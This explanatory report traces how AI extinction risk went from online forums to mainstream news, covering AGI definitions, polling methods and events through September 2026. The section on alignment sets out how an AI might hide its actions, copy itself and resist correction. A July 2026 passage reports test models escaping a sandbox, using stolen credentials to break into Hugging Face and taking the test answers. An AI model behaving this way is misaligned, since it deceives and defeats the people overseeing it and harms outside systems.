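# How San Francisco and the wider public see AI risk, and how AGI became mainstream news

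## What do "AGI", "AI risk" and "San Francisco" mean in this debate?

The debate over AI risk is about the harm that artificial intelligence might do, up to killing everyone. For years, the most extreme fear was discussed mainly by specialists, many of whom work for companies in and around San Francisco. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when researchers at one of those companies, Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. Specialists, journalists and pollsters now use the same few terms, but often in different senses. Some apparent disagreements about what people think of AI arise because pollsters asked different groups of people or asked about different risks.

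### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Definitions vary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or beats humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and turned that into a score. They divided human cognition into ten abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing, gave each a tenth of the marks, and borrowed the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got 27%,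 and its successor GPT-5 got 57% in 2025. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. (Newer models have since overtaken both.)

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms in its charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a cruder test, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this test because the iPhone made billions without being intelligent. OpenAI has since made AGI less central to its mission. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power. Some researchers would drop the idea of AGI altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman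 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that a definition hardly counts as one if nobody can measure it.

A headline about AGI can mean different things under different definitions. A system might outdo people at most paid desk work, and so come close to meeting OpenAI's definition, but fail the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. Two experts could then agree on what the system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

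Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The fear of extinction is mostly about superintelligence rather than AGI. AGI could lead to superintelligence by taking over AI research. If a system could design a better successor without human help, and the successor could do the same, AI might go from human level to far beyond it faster than anyone could check the results.

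### Alignment and the argument for extinction

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers intend, and misalignment is a failure to match. "Aims" here means what a system tends to bring about, whether or not it is conscious.

Misalignment is possible because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. Sometimes the feedback rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from sound feedback. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin,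 the agent still went to the old spot.

The basic argument for extinction extends this to much stronger systems. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, but they do not know how to guarantee that it will have the aims they intend. Whatever its aims, the system can better achieve them if nobody can switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere and resist correction. If it is capable enough to succeed, humans permanently lose control, and they survive only if the system's aims happen to allow it. Even if the system hates no one, people might die because they were in the way or because it put the resources they live on to another use.

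Each step is open to dispute. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: the AI must have sufficient capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with access to cloud computing or critical infrastructure. Some experts think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find extinction plausible enough to take seriously even at low odds, because the loss would be total. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet meet the first condition. That judgement quickly became dated, because AI has made large advances in autonomy and hacking ability over the past year.

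Strictly speaking, extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" is broader and also covers outcomes that some or all people survive, such as a permanent loss of control or the collapse of civilisation. P(doom) is a half-joking term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. It usually comes without an agreed definition or date, so the figures are hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but it may include futures in which most people live, so it doesn't show that he thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does.

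### What else "AI risk" can mean

Most of what people call AI risk does not involve extinction. The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use means using AI for scams, fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, as well as loss of control. Systemic risks arise from wide adoption, even when every system works as intended. The main examples are lost jobs and people becoming less able to think and choose for themselves. The list is incomplete. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition set aside to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems.

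The categories overlap in the most extreme cases. A terrorist who used AI to design a pandemic could cause mass death without any AI escaping control, and Axios notes that "doom" is a catch-all that includes such scenarios as well as rogue machines. A person with a high p(doom) may therefore worry mainly about people misusing AI.

Polls and headlines can put ordinary harms and extinction under the same label. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that Californians' most common worries about the risks of AI were privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. An editor could fairly summarise this as "Californians fear AI risks", but a reader who had just seen a story about extinction would easily think the summary referred to that. People may also have one worry without the other, since someone who expects to lose a job to AI may find the idea of extinction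 absurd.

### Insiders, Bay Area residents and the public

Writers often use "San Francisco" as shorthand for the AI industry, as they use "Hollywood" for the film industry, so the name covers two groups that have little in common.

Insiders are people who work in AI research and safety groups or at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many insiders live near San Francisco, but not all do. Hinton is at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, is at the Université de Montréal. Insiders also disagree with each other. They include executives racing to build AGI, employees who think the race is reckless, and researchers who consider the whole scenario far-fetched.

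"Bay Area residents" means all adults in the nine counties around San Francisco Bay: Alameda, Contra Costa, Marin, Napa, San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara, Solano and Sonoma. Vital Signs, a statistics site run by the regional planning agencies, puts the area's total population at about 7.66 million in 2025 and its employment at about 4.1 million jobs in 2024. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) counted nearly 99,000 workers with AI skills there, more than in any other North American centre. That is equivalent to about 1.3% of residents, or roughly one job in 40. The frontier labs employ fewer people still. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees company-wide at the end of September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Fortune (2026),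 drawing on the same CBRE research, counts 751,000 workers with AI skills across the United States and Canada, so about seven in eight of them are outside the Bay Area.

Most respondents in a Bay Area poll therefore do not work in AI, so the results don't show what people at the AI labs think. Respondents may still see AI differently from other Americans, because they encounter it earlier and depend on an economy that it has revived. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) found notable differences between Bay Area residents and other Californians, mostly about work and government.

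In most polling on AI extinction, "the public" means US adults or registered voters, represented by a sample of one or two thousand, but the exact group varies. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), for instance, reports the answers of 1,082 US adult citizens, so it leaves out immigrants without citizenship. A poll of registered voters also leaves out citizens who have not registered, who tend to be younger and poorer than those who have.

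### How an online poll works

Many polls on AI draw on an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers who have signed up to answer surveys online. The California survey by Klaus and colleagues is a typical example. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,510 adults in the state and kept the 1,500 who best matched a profile of the population by gender, age, race and education, taken from a large government survey. It then added 101 people from a separate sample of current and former community college students. Finally, it weighted the answers so that people from underrepresented groups counted for more and people from overrepresented groups counted for less. If young men make up 12% of the population but only 6% of a sample, each young man's answer counts about double. In this survey, the weights also accounted for how people voted in 2024.

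Weighting corrects only the imbalances the pollster knows about. An interviewee in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *When to quote survey results* recalls a survey in which the young men seemed unusually urban, white and educated. The company had recruited all of them through online gaming. Giving those men more weight would have corrected the share of young men in the sample but overrepresented gamers.

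The main alternative is a panel that the pollster recruits at random, by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses, so that people cannot volunteer. In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), Pew Research Center reported putting the same questions to 29,937 US adults in 2021, through three random panels and three opt-in providers, and comparing the answers with 28 benchmark figures from other sources. The average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the random panels. Nobody can run that check on a question about extinction, because no census records what people really believe about it.

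A poll's margin of error covers only the error that comes from random sampling. If a pollster drew many random samples in the same way, the result would land within the margin of the true figure about 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample and an answer near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people polled. With 2,000 people that gives 2.2 points, the same margin as in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unchecked AI development. Klaus and colleagues report 3.4 points for 1,601 people, where the formula gives 2.4, probably because their margin includes the extra uncertainty from weighting and the Bryson Gillette margin does not.

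Subgroups have much wider margins of error. About a fifth of Californians live in the Bay Area, so a statewide sample of 1,600 would include about 300 of them, giving a margin of nearly 6 points before any allowance for weighting. The formula does not strictly apply to samples of volunteers, so the polling firm Researchscape declines to give a theoretical margin for its own online samples. The margin also does not account for the effects of question wording, or of asking people who had never considered the issue before the poll.

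### Framing, agenda setting and salience

Polls record opinions at one moment. Researchers who study whether the news helped form those opinions use a few terms of their own.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject a story stresses, which affects what kind of problem the subject appears to be. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Some people framed his remark as a public relations blunder and others as fear marketing before the company sold shares to the public, while Axios framed it as a matter of public safety, comparing it to a Boeing safety chief warning passengers before take-off.

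Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which subjects people think are important. If a month of front-page stories about AI causing human extinction led more people to tell pollsters that AI is one of the country's biggest problems, the coverage would have set the agenda, even if no reader had changed their mind about how likely extinction is.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is separate from what they believe about it. Extinction risk has low salience for a voter who agrees that AI could end humanity but chooses a candidate based on electricity prices. Americans had begun to sour on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before extinction became a mainstream subject.

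## How did fear of AI extinction move from online forums into the news?

The fear that AI might kill everyone reached the news in stages. Hobbyists argued about it on mailing lists from the late 1990s. A philosopher's book and remarks by a few celebrities brought it into newspapers in 2014, and prominent AI researchers took it up in 2023. By July 2026, executives at rival AI companies were signing a joint statement about the risk of losing control of the technology.

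### Mailing lists and blogs

The first people to discuss the danger at length were mostly enthusiasts for the technology. In the 1990s the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation, ran an online discussion group for people who hoped to abolish disease, suffering and death. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports that its members wanted people to build superintelligence to achieve those goals. Bostrom joined the group in 1996 as a graduate student in London.

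Another participant was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher. On 1 January 2000 he posted a text called "The Plan to Singularity" to three such mailing lists, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. (The singularity is the supposed moment when machines smarter than people transform the world.) Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email on his own list, SL4, to February 2000. That July he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the three years after his January post, he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

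The SL4 mailing list was named for "shock level four", the category for the most startling ideas about future technology. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, a former subscriber says the list's biggest topic was AGI, especially whether it would be safe or dangerous if nobody took special care. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually convinced the subscriber, though not everyone on the list.

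The discussion moved to blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the contributors. At the end of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky spent weeks debating there whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave everyone else behind. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a site about how to reason better, because he and others on the lists had come to see poor reasoning as an obstacle to thinking about AI. He also wrote a long Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. When MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the organization, four named the fan fiction.

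*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of this community, identifies four ways in which its ideas developed and spread: online community-building (such as web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. None of these depended on journalists. The community also met in person. The former SL4 subscriber moved to Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, where MIRI is based, and found parties and shared houses with people from the forums. People who would later work at the AI companies, or argue with them, could therefore hear these ideas in person years before the ideas reached most newspaper readers.

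### Famous names, 2014 and 2015

General news outlets would not carry the idea until it had more respectable sponsors. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with AI as its main topic. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) also lists an April 2014 article that attracted much attention, written by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking.

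Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Khatchadourian thought it contributed less by offering new ideas than by imposing the rigour of analytic philosophy on "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. It became a New York Times best-seller with help from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who recommended it on Twitter in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Within days, the ABC News website published *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014), which introduced the book to readers through Musk, who had just finished it.

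Musk made the news again in October, when he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The Washington Post reported the remark, TIME rewrote the Post's story, and within three days the business magazine Fortune was running TIME's version, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014). The article is only a few short paragraphs long and gives no reason why AI might escape control.

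Hawking gave his best-known warning in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about an upgrade to his speech system, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution held humans back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quotes a more optimistic Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

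Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, which was a serious weakness in their case at the time. Khatchadourian noted that the people who saw no problem tended to work in the field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. AI systems of the day could barely guide a robot through a door. The two sides argued in blogs and the popular press rather than in scientific journals, so readers mostly saw caricatures of their views, in headlines about either doom or a reprieve from it.

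Campaigners tried to involve AI researchers. In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading researchers and published an open letter. The signatories wrote only that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, so sceptics could sign too. Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) names 15 outlets that covered the letter, including business titles such as the Financial Times, CNBC and The Economic Times, and six more that covered Musk's $10 million gift for research.

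Five years after Musk and Hawking made headlines, the fear of AI extinction was widely known but still had little standing among AI researchers. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), media reports relied heavily on science fiction, which put some academics off the subject. The paper identified no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length.

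### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Most people who had read that AI might one day surpass humans could now, for the first time, talk to a machine and judge for themselves how far it had come. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023.

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's second well-known letter made news around the world. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It proposed that the labs and outside experts use the pause to develop shared safety rules. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before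 training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and added, "That point is now."

The letter does not mention extinction. It raises the possibility that nonhuman minds might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and that people might lose control of civilisation, but it lists these risks alongside propaganda and the automation of jobs. This breadth probably helped attract signatures. On 29 March, Fortune put two technology celebrities first in its headline, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, also signed, and Mila, the institute he founded in Quebec, announced this in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures.

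Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. On the same day, TIME published his alternative, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He expected a superhumanly smart AI, built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. He argued that making one safe might take decades of research, and that humanity would get no second attempt if the first went wrong. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a falling cap on the computing power that anyone could use. He also argued that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

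The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction. She and several reporters chuckled. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Doocy asked, according to The Independent. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration already had a comprehensive blueprint for AI. She did not say whether it would press Congress to regulate, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Business Insider also reported on Yudkowsky's article, and an opinion column in the financial daily BusinessWorld, *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), opened with his prediction and called him "not some random Cassandra".

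People who had long discussed the idea disagreed over whether this publicity was welcome. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, one reader feared that talk of a ban would fail and cost them credibility. Another was frightened of AGI but put the chance of doom below 20%, and called the threat to bomb data centres insane. A third sent the article to four friends who neither worked on AI nor lived in the Bay Area. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but was willing to trust the experts and slow down. Another found the danger intuitive but thought the article was overwrought. Four friends can't represent TIME's readers, but their answers suggest that people could accept the case for caution without accepting, or even following, the argument that AI would cause extinction.

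Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at because he was a pioneer of the field. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the paper that he used to think AI smarter than people was decades away and no longer did. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that ChatGPT was then five months old and AI was still "mostly a story of astonishment". Much of what Hinton told the Times concerned nearer dangers, such as a flood of fake images and the loss of jobs. But journalists could no longer report that the fear came from outside the field, as they fairly had in 2015.

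On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It was also short enough for news reports to quote whole, and pollsters soon put similar wording to the public.

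Critics responded quickly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a wave of pushback in opinion pieces and on social media. It cites Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on the present harms of AI, who questioned in June 2023 whether the worry deserved serious attention. The journal Nature ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of the Cambridge centre, objected that responsible regulation had to deal with both present and future risks. By then the dispute itself had given reporters a reason to write about extinction, and they got another in November, when the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

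### How AGI became a business story

Business journalists could treat AGI as a curiosity that some technology executives liked to talk about until January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest about $10 billion more in OpenAI, a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI. Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI, and the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would have after AGI.

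These arrangements became important on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. To explain how a few directors could dismiss the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups, reporters had to say that the directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. Reuters also reported that some researchers had warned the board of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity.

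The episode spread the fear of extinction less than that report suggests. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Lichtenberg judges that much of the public saw an internal corporate drama. Readers of the business pages came to know AGI mainly as something companies were fighting over. Two senior OpenAI researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 amid disputes over safety, and again the news stayed largely within the technology world.

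AI executives suggested that AGI could be close. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI", the term he prefers, could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Both men were raising money at the time, which is a reason to discount what they wrote, but such forecasts were business news, right or wrong, because investors were acting on them. In April 2025, for example, investors valued Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion, although it had no product and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

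OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how far AGI had become a commercial term. A reader could follow the negotiations closely without learning that some of the people involved thought AGI might kill everyone. By 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise as a more conventional company, and the two sides had to settle what would happen to Microsoft's rights if OpenAI announced that it had built AGI. Under their October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement, and Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including those built after AGI.

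In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the US stock market that depended on the AI story at about 40%. This made a call to slow AI down news for people with pensions as well as for a few companies.

### A scenario, a book and a ban, 2025

Three attempts to reach a wider public followed in 2025, and people from the old forums were involved in the first two. *AI 2027*, published online in April, is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, and Scott Alexander, a blogger whose readership grew out of LessWrong, helped write it. It describes month by month how a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, until its systems are improving faster than the staff can check them. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival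 and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

Since Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, news stories about extinction had seldom explained how it was supposed to happen. The scenario gave readers a dated sequence of events that they could dispute step by step. The New York Times covered it on the day it came out, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it. The dates also carried a risk, because readers may dismiss the whole argument if the year in the title passes quietly.

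In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which restates for general readers the case Yudkowsky had made in TIME. It reached the New York Times best-seller list, as Bostrom's dense, philosophical *Superintelligence* had eleven years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade voters and politicians, and used parables in place of much of the technical argument.

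In October, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asked for much more than the earlier six-month pause. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, alongside people with no connection to AI and little to each other, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as for the pause letter. Anyone could sign either, so the increase shows that the campaign reached more people, but it is weak evidence of how many people in general agreed.

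### The employees' letter of July 2026

The leading labs made most of the important news in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Anthropic wanted a globally coordinated way to slow or pause development. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) is typical of the trade press coverage.

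On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a break-in by two of its own models, which it had been testing on cybersecurity tasks in a sealed environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the models found an unknown flaw that let them onto the open internet. They used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Nobody had told the models to do this, and they gained only a better score, but it was a documented case of AI systems escaping their makers' confinement. Until then, campaigners had mostly had to ask people to imagine such an event. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

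A week later, employees of several rival labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond human understanding or control. They said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that there was no way to coordinate a global slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

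The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), who copied the list, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous. By early August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The letter is therefore strong evidence that concern had spread to the top of the industry, but weaker evidence of what employees would have written without their employers' approval.

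The request was also modest. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. Not all headlines kept this distinction. In a list compiled by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the NBC News headline describes scientists asking for "tools to pace AI development", while Bloomberg's describes workers calling on the US to "pace tech growth". A CNN story on the website of the Los Angeles television station ABC7 went further, with the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

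The industry was also divided that month. Days earlier, most of the big technology companies had signed a different open letter, urging the Trump administration to protect open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it. Open-weights models complicate any plan to pace AI, because no company or government can recall one once it is released.

The July statement is about control, oversight and buying time, and contains nothing about extinction. An official in Washington could discuss those subjects without sounding far-fetched. A few signatories were blunter in their personal comments beneath the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes able to build ever better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that people would have to coordinate to slow the race towards it if they were to survive.

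## Why did the warnings of September 2026 reach a mass audience?

A resignation six weeks after the employees' letter drew far more attention than the letter had. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that AI could soon kill everyone. Two days later his post had 142 million views. More senior people had been giving similar warnings for years. This one probably spread because colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with it, at a time when many Americans were already angry with the AI industry. Once it took off, the attention attracted more. All this happened within a few days, so nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed.

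### From a resignation to the evening news

The week began with a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On Sunday 6 September he wrote that an all-out race looked "absurd" to anyone who understood how much was at stake, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Tuesday he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that executives chose their words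 to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clearly on track to have one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

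On Wednesday the story was in the general news. Anderson Cooper and Bret Baier of Fox News each interviewed Coxon on television. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026), he compares the development of AI to *The Terminator*. National Public Radio followed on Thursday with an interview by Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue*. The celebrity site TMZ covered Cooper's interview in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026), who reports on AI, recalls a friend who covers arts and culture for a local newsroom asking their group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".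 It was the first time such a warning had come up in the chat.

Coxon was an unlikely person to start all this, having worked at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still had equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. That is milder than his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

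### Congress, the companies and the president

Members of Congress from both parties responded within a day, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) collected their replies. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wrote of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited colleagues to a briefing the following week. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. His reply is better evidence of a shift than those of long-standing critics, because he had the least to gain politically from agreeing.

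Others rejected the warning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. At the time, the Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips AI runs on, argued that people were spreading fear to drum up cybersecurity business. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang sells more chips if AI grows with few restrictions. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, had no such interest. He considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic way AI would kill every human.

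The heads of the AI companies mostly agreed with the people who were worried. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that prevention could keep up. The danger he described most vividly was a swarm of AI agents that might be able, in six to twelve months, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and asked other companies to do the same. Isaac (2026), in the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, says that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that the pace should be slower, though none of them had committed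 to a particular speed.

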